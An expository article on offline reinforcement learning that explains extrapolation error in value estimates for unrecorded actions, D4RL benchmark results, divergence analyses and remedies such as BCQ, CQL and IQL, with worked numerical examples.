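# Extrapolation error in batch reinforcement learning, and whether model-generated transitions can safely fill the gaps in the data

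## Learning from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning about choosing actions over time. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for each immediate result, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total score over the long run. In the usual, online form, the agent gathers its own experience by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, also known as batch reinforcement learning, it must learn a good way of acting solely from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results, usually someone else's. "Batch" is the older name, but Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, preferred "offline" because a batch can also mean the portion of data that an algorithm processes at one time.

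To improve on the behavior recorded in a fixed dataset, an agent must judge actions whose outcomes the dataset doesn't contain. Its estimates for these actions can be badly wrong, which researchers call extrapolation error. One proposed remedy is to learn a simulator of the environment from the same dataset and use it to generate the missing experience. Assessing how far to trust that experience, especially in regions the data doesn't cover, first requires a few definitions.

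### States, actions and values

At each time step, the agent takes an action *a* in state *s*, and the environment returns a reward *r* and moves to a next state *s′*. The record (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*) is called a transition, and an offline dataset is a large collection of transitions. In a hospital, the state might be a patient's vital signs and test results, the action a drug dose, and the reward some measure of recovery. The standard formalism, the Markov decision process, assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. This assumption fits patients poorly because tests reveal only part of their condition, and Levine and colleagues suggest a partially observed version for medicine.

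A policy, written π, assigns to each state an action or a probability for each available action. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the actions in the dataset. It may be one program or many doctors with different habits, and the learner often has no description of it beyond the data.

The agent's aim is a high return, the discounted sum of rewards from some point onward:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

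The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite when a task has no end and the rewards are bounded (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*).

The central quantity in what follows is the Q-value. Q(*s*, *a*) under a policy π is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following π from then on. The first action need not be one that π would choose, which is what makes Q-values useful for improvement: an agent that knew them could compare every available action in a state and pick the best. They satisfy a recursive identity, the Bellman equation:

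Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here E means the average over the next states *s′* that the environment may produce and the next actions *a′* that π may choose. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads. Read as an instruction, the same identity gives a learning rule, the Bellman update, which the agent applies to one transition at a time:

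Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The expression r + γQ(s′, a′) is the target, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves towards it. Suppose the current estimate is 40, the reward is 1, the estimate for the next state and action is 50, and γ is 0.99. The target is then 50.5, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to 41.05. Updating one estimate towards a target that contains another is called bootstrapping. It lets an agent learn from single transitions without waiting for the episode to end, but it also spreads errors in one Q-value to others.

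Most of the methods discussed below are actor-critic methods, which train two functions together, usually neural networks. The actor is the current policy, and the critic estimates that policy's Q-values. To train the critic, the algorithm draws transitions from the data, uses the actor to choose an action *a′* in each next state, computes the target, and reduces the squared difference between the target and the critic's estimate. To train the actor, it draws states from the data, uses the actor to generate actions in those states, and makes the actions to which the critic assigns above-average values more probable. This second step does not use the recorded actions. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a widely used example. Such algorithms can already learn from old data produced by other policies, so in principle it is almost trivial to turn one into an offline method by filling its memory with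 the dataset and collecting no new steps.

The methods described so far are model-free, meaning the agent learns values or a policy directly from transitions. A model-based method also learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action, and may use it to simulate sequences of steps called rollouts.

### Why anyone would learn this way

In some fields, an agent cannot learn by trial and error. Levine and colleagues observe that clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and a partly trained one would not be allowed to. But hospitals keep treatment histories, and the physicians' choices in them can serve as the recorded actions. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) groups robotic surgery and autonomous driving with sepsis care as fields where trial and error is ruled out. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement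 Learning*, adds drones, which cannot crash thousands of times in the real world in order to learn.

In robotics, the reason for using a fixed dataset is more often the effort of collecting new data. A robot arm can practise, but a home robot would have to practise each skill in enough different kitchens to cope with a new one. Levine and colleagues imagine pooling all the data the robot has ever recorded. If it had cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, it might then be able to cook a soup with onions and carrots without any new data.

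An agent learning from a fixed dataset cannot correct its value estimates by trying actions. If an online agent overestimates an action's value in some state, its policy favours the action, the agent tries it and gets a lower reward than expected, and the next update lowers the estimate. An offline agent's policy favours the action just as strongly, but the agent cannot try it during training, so the estimate stays high and bootstrapping spreads the error to the states that lead to this one. The agent only tests its estimates in the environment once the policy is deployed, after training has ended.

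The agent also cannot collect more data where the dataset is sparse. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey written with health applications in mind, warns that bold exploration can be unsafe in regions that the offline data fail to represent. The most informative experiments are therefore often the hardest to justify.

Imitating the behaviour policy would avoid the problem, but the agent would inherit that policy's faults. An agent can also improve on its data without guesswork by combining parts of different recorded journeys, which is known as stitching. If one journey runs from A to B and another from B to C, the agent can join them into a new journey from A to C using only recorded steps. The problem arises when a better course of action includes a step that is missing from the data.

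### Unseen actions and unseen states

A step can be missing from the records in two ways. They may include many patients in a given condition but none who received a certain dose, so that action is unseen in a familiar state. Or they may include no patients in that condition, so every dose is unseen.

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines the support for a state *s* as the set of actions whose frequency in the data, given *s*, exceeds a small threshold. An unseen action is one outside that set, and for an unseen state the set is empty. In a task with continuous quantities such as joint angles, hardly any state occurs twice, so the line between seen and unseen is less sharp in practice, and "familiar" has to mean that the data contain close neighbours. Coverage is how much of what a policy would visit lies within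 the support.

Unseen actions and unseen states arise at different stages. In the Bellman update, *s* and *s′* both come from the dataset, and only *a′* comes from the policy. A model-free critic trained on recorded transitions must therefore estimate values for unseen actions in recorded states, but never for unseen states. Its policy encounters unseen states after deployment, when an unfamiliar action leads to one. A rollout in a dynamics model can reach unseen states during training, and the critic must then estimate their values.

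Drifting into unfamiliar states harms even an agent that never estimates a value. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a 2011 theorem by Stéphane Ross and colleagues about a learner that copies perfect demonstrations. If the learner errs with probability ε on states like those in its data, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes over a task of H steps grows as H²ε, because one mistake can take it to a state where it has no guarantee of accuracy, and it may keep erring until the task ends. If the learner can instead visit states under its own policy and receive the correct actions there, the bound grows only as Hε. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in ten thousand, H²ε is 100 and Hε is 0.1. This is a worst case, and on many tasks the learner makes fewer mistakes. Since every state in the data comes with the correct action, the gap between the bounds is due entirely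 to which states the learner could visit.

### The D4RL benchmark

Most results in this field are scores on D4RL, a collection of datasets and simulated tasks released by Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020). They chose simulators because scoring a new policy on a real system means running it there, and methods for scoring it from old data alone were not reliable enough. The tasks include mazes, a robot hand, a kitchen and driving, but three simulated bodies that learn to move forward appear most often: the one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker2d and the running halfcheetah. The original release has four main types of dataset for each of these bodies.

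| Type | Where the data come from | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| random | a policy with random initial settings | 1 million |
| medium | one policy, trained online with SAC and stopped early | 1 million |
| medium-replay | everything the agent experienced on its way to the medium level | about 201,000 for hopper, 101,000 for each of the others |
| medium-expert | equal parts expert data and data from a weaker policy | 2 million |

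The dataset types differ in coverage as well as quality. Medium data come from a single policy and so tend to be narrow, while medium-replay data come from many successive policies, most of them worse than the medium policy.

To compare tasks with different reward scales, Fu and colleagues normalise the return:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

An agent that acts at random scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100. A policy that does worse than random scores below 0, and one that beats the expert scores above 100.

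Their own results show how much performance can drop without interaction. For these three bodies the reference expert is an SAC agent trained online, so online SAC scores 100 by construction. Trained only on the medium dataset, SAC scored −4.3 on halfcheetah and 0.8 on hopper. The comparison with 100 is a little unfair, because the online agent collected much better data than the medium policy ever produced. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, is a fairer comparison, and it scored 36.1 and 29.0 on the same two datasets. The data therefore contained usable behaviour, but SAC, which is designed to improve on behaviour, did about as badly as random actions.

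Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) write in *Minari*, a paper on a newer dataset library, that D4RL is still the default benchmark. Because D4RL depends on simulator software that is no longer maintained, they regenerated its maze, hand and kitchen tasks on current software. For the locomotion tasks, they made new datasets with stronger experts: the halfcheetah expert earns 1.34 times the return of D4RL's, and the walker2d expert 1.49 times. A score of 100 on the new data therefore represents a higher return than a score of 100 on D4RL, so the two are not directly comparable.

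Their tables also report the best version of each policy from training, because the performance of actor-critic methods can collapse late in training on narrow data. They acknowledge that this makes the methods look better. Finding the best version requires running every version in a simulator, which a hospital does not have.

### What "safe" can mean

Papers on offline learning use the word "safe" freely. Ni and colleagues, for instance, describe the field's dominant principle as being pessimistic about actions outside the dataset so that policies stay safe and robust. "Safe" can mean at least three different things in a phrase like that, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

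A claim that using model-generated transitions is safe can mean three things. A safe estimate means that the return the agent predicts for its policy does not exceed the return the policy actually earns. A safe improvement means that the new policy does no worse than the behaviour policy. Fu and colleagues have this in mind when they list performance below that of the provided behaviour among the failures an algorithm should avoid. Safe operation means that the deployed policy keeps out of harmful states, which is what a patient or a passenger would take "safe" to mean.

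Suppose the treatments in a hospital's records earn an average return of 50. A learned policy with a predicted return of 30 and a true return of 40 has a safe estimate, because the prediction doesn't exceed the true return, but the policy is worse than the recorded treatments. A second policy, with a predicted return of 90 and a true return of 60, is a real improvement, but its estimate is far too high, so anyone who chose it was lucky. A third, with a predicted return of 55 and a true return of 60, passes the first two tests because its estimate is safe and it improves on the records. It fails the third because, although it treats most patients slightly better, it sends a few into shock, which the doctors had always avoided.

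If the estimate of a policy's return is safe and exceeds the behaviour policy's return, which one can approximate by averaging the recorded returns, then the improvement is safe too. Much of the theory of pessimism, the practice of deliberately assigning low values to poorly known actions or states, relies on this step. Neither a safe estimate nor a safe improvement guarantees safe operation, because a return is an average, and a rare disaster can have little effect on it unless the reward function penalises the disaster heavily enough. D4RL scores have the same limitation. Comparing a method's score with the behaviour policy's shows whether the method improved on its data, but a simulated hopper that falls over loses only the reward it would have earned by staying up.

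## How the value of an unrecorded action goes wrong

The error starts in the target of the Bellman update, r + γQ(s′, a′), when the policy chooses an action a′ that was never recorded in s′. No transition in the dataset begins with the pair (s′, a′), so no update corrects Q(s′, a′) directly. The neural network still outputs a value for that pair, and the update moves the value of a recorded pair towards a target that includes it.

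Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the result extrapolation error and traced it to three causes. The simplest is absent data: if the dataset contains nothing close to (*s′*, *a′*), the estimate may be arbitrarily bad. Another, which they call model bias, affects pairs that the dataset does contain. The update averages over the recorded next states, whose frequencies may differ from the environment's true probabilities. If three patients received a drug and all three recovered, the update treats recovery as certain. ("Model" here means only the frequencies implicit in the data, so a model-free agent has this bias too.) The last cause, training mismatch, remains even when data are plentiful. Training minimises the average squared error over the dataset, so the network fits common pairs more closely than rare ones, which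 a new policy may favour. One could give more weight to the transitions that the new policy would produce, but Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *Frictional Q-Learning* that no weighting can recover an absent pair.

### The error as a recursion

Fujimoto and colleagues worked out the error exactly for problems small enough to keep every Q-value in a table. They define a second environment based on the dataset. After a recorded state-action pair, this environment moves to each next state as often as that transition occurs in the data. After an unrecorded pair, the episode ends with a reward equal to the pair's initial value in the table. Q-learning, the form of the Bellman update that always uses the highest-valued next action, finds the optimal values of this second environment when it runs on the dataset. An unrecorded pair therefore keeps its initial value throughout training.

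Let *p* be the true transition probabilities and *p*_B those of the environment built from the data. Let Q be the policy's true value and Q_B its value in the built environment. The error is ε(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − Q_B(*s*, *a*), which is negative when the estimate is too high, and it satisfies

ε(s, a) = Σ_s′ [p(s′|s, a) − p_B(s′|s, a)] · [r(s, a, s′) + γ Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) Q_B(s′, a′)]
  + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) ε(s′, a′)

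For each possible next state, the first line multiplies the error in its probability by the estimated worth of arriving there. Wrong probabilities do little harm if all the likely next states are worth about the same. The second line adds the errors in value at the next state-action pairs, averaged over the real environment's transitions and the policy's actions, and discounted by γ. A pair with perfect data can therefore have a badly wrong value because of an error at a later pair.

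The error is zero for all possible rewards only if the two environments match on every pair that the policy visits. One recorded transition for each of those pairs is enough in a deterministic environment, but a random one may require infinitely many. Kim and Lee note that the known bound on the error grows as 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from how large the values in the first line can become, and the other from the number of steps over which errors add up in the second line.

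### Stay or jump

In a small example, an agent has one state and two actions, "stay" and "jump". "Stay" gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state, while "jump" gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. The dataset records only "stay". With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. What the agent learns depends on the value its network assigns to "jump" while it trains on "stay".

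Suppose the network values "jump" at a fixed 12. The policy prefers "jump", so the target for "stay" is 1 + 0.9 × 12, and the value of "stay" rises to 11.8. The true value of staying once and then jumping is 1, so the error for "stay" is 1 − 11.8 = −10.8. The recursion gives the same error. The error for "jump" is −12, because its reward is 12 in the built environment and 0 in the real one. The data on "stay" are perfect, so the first line of the recursion contributes nothing to the error for "stay", and the second contributes 0.9 × (−12) = −10.8.

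Now suppose the network always rates "jump" 2 above "stay", as might happen if the two values share most of the network's weights and rise together. The target becomes 1 + 0.9 × (Q + 2), where Q is the estimated value of "stay". Q equals this target only at 28, so the gap of 2 inflates the estimate from 10 to 28.

If the network's value for "jump" is always 1.2 times its value for "stay", the values never settle. The target for "stay" is 1 + 1.08Q, where Q is its current value and 1.08 is 0.9 × 1.2, and this target exceeds Q whenever Q is positive. If "stay" starts at 10 and moves all the way to the target at each update, it rises to 11.8, 13.7 and 15.8, and passes 1,000 within fifty updates. At a ratio of 1.1, the product is 0.99, so "stay" settles, but at 100.

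In all these cases the agent jumps and earns 0, although its dataset contained an action worth 10. The inflated value of "stay" doesn't change this, because the agent jumps whenever its estimate for "jump" is higher. When the values settle, whether at 11.8 or 28, the training loss doesn't reveal the error, because the estimate for the recorded transition matches its target exactly.

### Why the errors lean upwards

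A network won't necessarily overrate "jump". If it had valued "jump" at 5, the agent would have stayed and earned 10. But a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose two unrecorded actions are both truly worth 10, and each estimate is independently 3 too high or 3 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two averages 11.5, because it is 13 unless both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages 12.99. Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to the values of earlier states. Fujimoto and colleagues likewise note that extrapolation error has no inherent upward bias but acquires one through maximisation.

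An online agent corrects its overestimates by acting on them, so in the example a few bad episodes would bring "jump" down to 0 and "stay" back to 10. Overestimates can also help it explore, because they send it to the actions it has the least data on. Underestimates can last longer online, since the agent avoids an underrated action until it tries it at random. An offline agent can't test its estimates, so both kinds of error persist.

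### The Hopper experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues looked for this failure in the simulated hopper, using DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic algorithm. In each experiment, one DDPG agent acted and collected data, and a second, with its own random starting weights, trained on those data without acting. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. To check the second agent's critic, they ran that agent's current policy from 100 sampled state-action pairs to the end of the episode and compared the returns with the critic's estimates.

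| Experiment | Data for the second agent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | all 1 million transitions from the first agent's training, with heavy random noise in its actions to widen coverage | poor performance, very unstable values |
| Concurrent | the same growing store of transitions that the first agent learns from, at the same time, with light noise | worse than the first agent in every trial, with diverging values |
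| Imitation | 1 million transitions from a fully trained expert | rapidly diverging values, failure to learn |

The concurrent experiment is the most surprising because both agents ran the same algorithm on the same data. The first agent's values remained stable throughout. The second agent started with different weights and did not affect which data were stored. In the imitation experiment, the agent had the best data but soon stopped choosing the expert's actions. Expert data contain few poor actions, so they give a critic little evidence that other actions are bad.

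Coverage seems to matter more than the quality of the recorded behaviour. The same researchers trained DDPG on 5,000 steps of purely random actions in two much smaller tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, and it learned both. Random actions cover a small task well, but they would rarely get a hopper far enough for the data to include good hopping.

### Two agents, one stream of data

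Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, systematically studied the concurrent design, which they called tandem learning. An active agent plays an Atari video game, and a passive agent trains on the same batches of transitions in the same order. Both agents estimate a Q-value for every joystick action and normally take the action with the highest value, and only their starting weights differ.

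Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately, even though the active agent had succeeded with the same data. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states on average. Their value estimates were similar for the actions that the active agent usually took and less similar for other actions. But the passive agent strongly overestimated some values in only about 12 games, which suggests that such overestimation cannot explain most of the failures.

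To isolate the effect of bootstrapping, the researchers computed the passive agent's targets from the active agent's values. The passive agent then no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but the gap in performance narrowed only a little. In a harder test, they copied a trained agent, froze the original, and continued to train the copy on data the original generated as it kept playing. Although the copy started with a good policy and its data came from that same policy, its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

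The copy also collapsed when its targets used the recorded next action, and when they used the total reward that actually followed, with no bootstrapping. No unrecorded action entered a target in those runs. The copy estimated the usual actions well and the rare ones badly, and it chose a rare action whenever that action's estimate was highest. Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that the collapse is caused by a network extrapolating from data that cover too few actions, and that bootstrapping amplifies the problem.

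Extrapolation error can mislead the agent when it chooses an action, even if the error never entered a training target. The supplement to Fujimoto and colleagues' paper gives a two-state example. In state 1, action *a* gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action *b* gives no reward and leads back to state 1. The dataset holds only these two transitions, which are the best possible behaviour. An older method without a neural network estimates an action's value from the recorded states in which it was taken. At γ = 0.9, it correctly values *a* in state 1 at 5.26 and *b* in state 2 at 4.74. But the dataset contains each action only once, so the method also values *a* at 5.26 in state 2, and the agent chooses *a* there and receives no reward. The policy is wrong even though every recorded state-action pair has the right value, so a remedy that corrects only the targets is incomplete.

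Several variations of the experiment support the importance of coverage. The passive agent did relatively better when the active one acted more randomly. It did no better when the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, which adds randomness without adding new choices. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so too little training does not explain its poor performance. On small control tasks, the gap between the two agents shrank with wider networks and grew with deeper ones.

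The most effective change was to let the passive agent generate some of its own training data. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the data came from the agent's own play, and it vanished at 50 per cent. But in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024), a passive agent that generated 10 per cent of the data still performed much worse than its partner.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the tandem experiment on 31 tasks in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. They used DreamerV3, an agent that learns a dynamics model and trains its policy entirely on rollouts in that model. Agents that trained only on another agent's data again tended to fall behind. On some tasks they fell behind even when they received the active agent's model, so the failure can also arise inside rollouts. Adding about 10 per cent self-generated data largely restored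 their performance.

### How one update feeds the next

The tandem experiments do not explain why values settle in some runs and explode in others. In the stay-or-jump example, the outcome depends on how much the value of "jump" changes when an update raises the value of "stay" by 1. It changes by 0 if the value of "jump" is fixed, by 1 if its advantage over "stay" is constant, and by 1.2 if its ratio to "stay" is constant. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, showed how to measure this effect in a real network.

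Let *x* be a recorded state-action pair, and let *x\** be the next state paired with the action the policy would take there. The measurement relies on the neural tangent kernel, k(*x*, *x\**), which is the inner product of the network's gradients at the two inputs. It gives how much a small training step on one input changes the output for the other. A step that raises Q(*x*) in proportion to k(*x*, *x*) also raises Q(*x\**) in proportion to k(*x\**, *x*), which raises the target by γ times that amount. If γk(*x\**, *x*) is larger than k(*x*, *x*), the target rises faster than the estimate, so each update widens the gap between them. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation.

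For a whole dataset, the same comparison becomes a matrix, where X is the set of recorded pairs, X* the set of pairs used in the targets, and K the table of kernel values between two sets:

A = γK(X*, X) − K(X, X)

The largest eigenvalue of A is the self-excitation eigenvalue measure, or SEEM. Errors grow if it is positive and die away if it is negative. For a single transition with k(*x*, *x*) = 1, SEEM is γk(*x\**, *x*) − 1, which gives −1, −0.1 and +0.08 in the stay-or-jump example. In the −0.1 case, "stay" settles at 28. A negative SEEM means training will converge, but possibly to values far too high.

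When Yue and colleagues trained critics on D4RL tasks with different discount factors, the runs with a positive SEEM were the ones whose values eventually passed one million. Their theory also predicts how the values grow. In one run with a two-layer network and plain gradient descent, they used steps 450 to 500 to forecast a collapse at step 605, and at that step the network's output stopped being a valid number. With Adam, the optimiser most people use, values grow more slowly, in proportion to the training time raised to the power of the number of layers. The analysis leaves out a common stabiliser, a slowly updated copy of the critic that computes the targets. It also assumes that the policy's actions and the relative sizes of the kernel values stop changing after a while, which the researchers observed but could not explain.

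In the usual kind of network, whose units pass positive signals unchanged and block negative ones, an update can have a larger effect on inputs further away. Far from the data, such a network becomes a linear function, so any trend at the edge continues without limit. In a two-layer example from the same paper, a change at the point (0.1, 0.2) produced a change about 4.5 times as large at (4, 4). The highest estimates therefore tend to lie at the extremes of the action range, such as full force at every joint. The policy moves toward those actions, and the targets then use their estimated values.

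### Layer normalisation and its limits

Layer normalisation weakens this link. For each input, it rescales a hidden layer's outputs to a standard average and spread, so the signals cannot keep growing as inputs get more remote. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) proves that this caps the gradient with respect to the critic's final weights, whatever the input. Yue and colleagues found that, with layer normalisation, an update has its largest effect at the trained point and less effect farther away. On a walker2d dataset, layer normalisation kept SEEM low and the values stable, while weight decay and dropout, two standard regularisation methods in supervised learning, failed to prevent divergence.

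Layer normalisation helped most where data were scarce. Yue and colleagues kept a random 1 per cent of the transitions in nine D4RL locomotion datasets and added layer normalisation to existing offline methods. CQL's total score rose from 50 to 300, and TD3+BC's from 70 to 228. A total of 300 over nine tasks averages about 33 per task, a third of the way from random to expert performance. With the full datasets, normalisation barely changed the scores. It stops the values from exploding but adds no information about what an unrecorded action would have done.

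A bounded value can still be too high. In *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), researchers trained critics using only recorded actions, even in the targets, and then searched for the action that each critic rated highest. On hopper-medium, the recorded actions averaged 62 per cent of the greatest possible size, while the top-rated ones averaged 95 per cent without layer normalisation and 94 per cent with it. On three other datasets, the top-rated actions averaged 98 or 99 per cent either way. As in the tandem experiments, the critic overrated unfamiliar actions that had never entered its targets. The paper's remedy is to scale up the rewards and add a penalty that lowers the values of physically impossible actions, so that estimates tend to decrease beyond the edge of the data.

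Extrapolation is less of a problem for actions close to the recorded ones. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound, for idealised networks of infinite width, on how far the learned value of an action can differ from that of a nearby recorded action. The estimate can still be wrong, because the true value may change abruptly between the two actions, as when a slightly longer step takes a robot off a ledge.

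### The loss and the optimiser

*Less is More* (Qiao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) looks for the source of instability in the training procedure itself. Critics minimise the squared difference between a value estimate and its target. That difference varies least when the two fluctuate together, so minimising it tends to make the values of a state-action pair and its successor respond alike to small changes in their inputs. This coupling can destabilise training, and the effect is strongest with small datasets and far from the data. Drawing each training batch from one cluster of similar transitions and adding a corrective penalty improved returns by up to 30 per cent over earlier methods.

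*AdamO* (Qiao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reworks the stability condition to account for Adam, which uses a running average of past gradients and a separate step size for each weight. Errors die away exactly when the spectral radius of a certain matrix, the factor by which they eventually grow or shrink at each step, is below one. Like the earlier analysis, this condition applies only near the end of training, when the gradients and the policy's actions have nearly stopped changing. It also explains why errors seldom grow this way in ordinary supervised learning, where the targets are fixed and the feedback term is therefore missing.

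The main example is TD3+BC, which keeps its policy close to the recorded actions. It converged on a walker2d dataset but diverged on pen-human, in which a simulated hand learns from human demonstrations to reorient a pen. Its pen-human score rose from −4.1 to 83.1 with a modified optimiser that stops each layer from stretching some directions much more than others. With the same change, the score of ReBRAC, a related method, fell from 105.4 to 102.5. The modified optimiser prevents some training runs from collapsing and makes less difference to those that were already stable.

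### Warning signs

Someone training an agent offline can watch for several signs of inflated Q-values without touching the environment. The simplest is an estimate above r_max/(1 − γ), because no true Q-value can exceed that ceiling if no reward exceeds r_max. The ceiling is 10 in the stay-or-jump example, so an estimate of 11.8 must be too high. In a task where good policies earn far less than the maximum reward at each step, estimates can be badly inflated long before they reach the ceiling. SEEM can give an earlier warning. In the runs that Yue and colleagues tracked, the values stayed stable until SEEM rose to a large positive number. Another bad sign is a policy whose actions have drifted to the limits of their range when the recorded actions lie well inside it.

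These signs indicate divergence and gross overestimation, but an agent can fail without either. In the tandem experiments, passive agents did not strongly overestimate values in most of the 57 games, yet they commonly played far worse than their partners. The researchers could measure this gap only by having the passive agents play the games.

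## Methods that keep to the recorded actions

The most direct remedies for extrapolation error either stop the policy from choosing unrecorded actions or keep the values of those actions out of training. These methods need no dynamics model, so they are the baseline that methods using synthetic transitions have to beat.

### Choosing among likely actions

Fujimoto and colleagues followed their Hopper experiments with batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which limits the policy to actions that resemble the data. A generative model G learns to produce, for any state, the kind of action the behaviour policy took there. BCQ draws *n* candidates from G, lets a second network ξ adjust each by at most Φ, and picks the result with the highest Q-value:

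π(s) = aₖ + ξ(s, aₖ), where k = argmaxᵢ Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ)) and a₁, …, aₙ ~ G(s)

The training targets use candidates from the same source. In the stay-or-jump example, G was trained only on "stay", so the target for "stay" is 1 + 0.9Q and the estimate converges to its true value of 10. BCQ amounts to imitation with one candidate and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning with many candidates and unlimited adjustment.

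Fujimoto and colleagues analyse a simpler version that keeps its values in a table and takes the maximum only over actions recorded in *s′*. They prove that in a deterministic environment with finitely many states and actions, it converges to the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. This policy therefore does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the batch. The proof assumes the usual conditions on step sizes and repeated sampling. It also assumes a coherent batch, meaning that the data continue from every recorded next state unless the episode ends there. A batch of complete episodes is always coherent.

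This guarantee of safe improvement is narrow. It doesn't extend to random outcomes, and it compares the learned policy only with policies made of recorded actions. It therefore leaves out a good treatment that the doctors occasionally chose but that doesn't appear in the sample. The neural-network version can also generate actions that nobody took.

BCQ's value estimates stayed stable, and it was the only algorithm tested that matched or beat the behaviour policy in every task. Plain behavioural cloning did better on pure expert data, but BCQ clearly outperformed the demonstrator when trained on 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30 per cent of the time and added noise to its other actions.

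### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the policy free and changes the critic. It adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

α · (E_{a~μ}[Q(s, a)] − E_{a~data}[Q(s, a)]) + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

Here μ is a distribution that favours actions with high estimates, such as the current policy. Minimising the first term lowers the values of the actions μ picks and raises those of recorded actions. In a table of values, the minimum for a recorded pair is

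Q(s, a) = target − α · [μ(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1]

where β(a|s) is the action's frequency in the data. Suppose doctors gave drug A to 10 per cent of patients in some condition and drug B to the rest, and the new policy gives each to half. Each update then puts the value of A 4α below its target and the value of B about 0.44α above. The policy's average value falls by 1.78α, although B taken alone may now be overrated.

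Kumar and colleagues prove the corresponding general result. When μ equals the policy and α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value in every recorded state. This is a safe estimate in the sense used earlier. With more data, a smaller α is enough. But the proof assumes that every action was recorded at least once in every recorded state. For an action that was not, the formula divides by zero. No target offsets the penalty, so in a table the action's value would fall without limit. A neural network's shared weights limit the fall, but the theorem no longer determines how much the value should drop, and CQL lowers the values of good unrecorded actions along with bad ones.

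### Learning from recorded actions alone

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid asking for the value of an unrecorded action at any point in training. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains a second function, V(*s*), to estimate the value of the better recorded actions in a state, and uses it in the targets:

L_V = E[w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²], with w = τ if Q(s, a) > V(s) and 1 − τ otherwise

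L_Q = E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²]

The first loss is expectile regression. At τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions. At τ = 0.9, the loss weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so V moves towards the value of the best action. If a state has two equally common recorded actions worth 0 and 10, V is 5 at τ = 0.5 and 9 at τ = 0.9. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the maximum over actions in the support. But if the best action is rare, τ must be very close to 1 for V to approach that action's value. If only one record in a hundred has the action worth 10 and the rest have the action worth 0, V is 0.83 at τ = 0.9 and 5 at τ = 0.99. High values of τ also make the optimisation harder.

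IQL uses two functions to avoid overvaluing actions that led to good states by luck. A risky treatment that usually fails will sometimes lead to a good state, and an expectile taken over outcomes would give too much weight to those rare successes. IQL therefore takes the expectile over actions only and a plain average over next states.

To keep unrecorded actions out of the policy as well, IQL trains it to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]). β is now a constant that sets how strongly the policy prefers high-valued actions.

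### Stitching

All these methods can still combine parts of different recorded journeys into one that nobody recorded. Suppose the data contain two journeys. One runs from A through B to C and earns nothing, and the other runs from D through B to E and earns 10 on arrival. The step from B to E is worth 10, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the step from A to B is worth 9, and an agent starting at A learns to go through B to E. An agent that only imitated the data would go from B to C half the time.

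Bootstrapping carries the value of E back to A. In harder problems it must do so over many steps, and methods that improve on the behaviour policy only once do this poorly. Kostrikov and colleagues showed the difference in a small U-shaped maze, using data from one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. A one-step method first estimates the behaviour policy's return, and because that policy is mostly random, the estimated values shrink quickly with distance from the goal. IQL's values closely matched the optimal ones.

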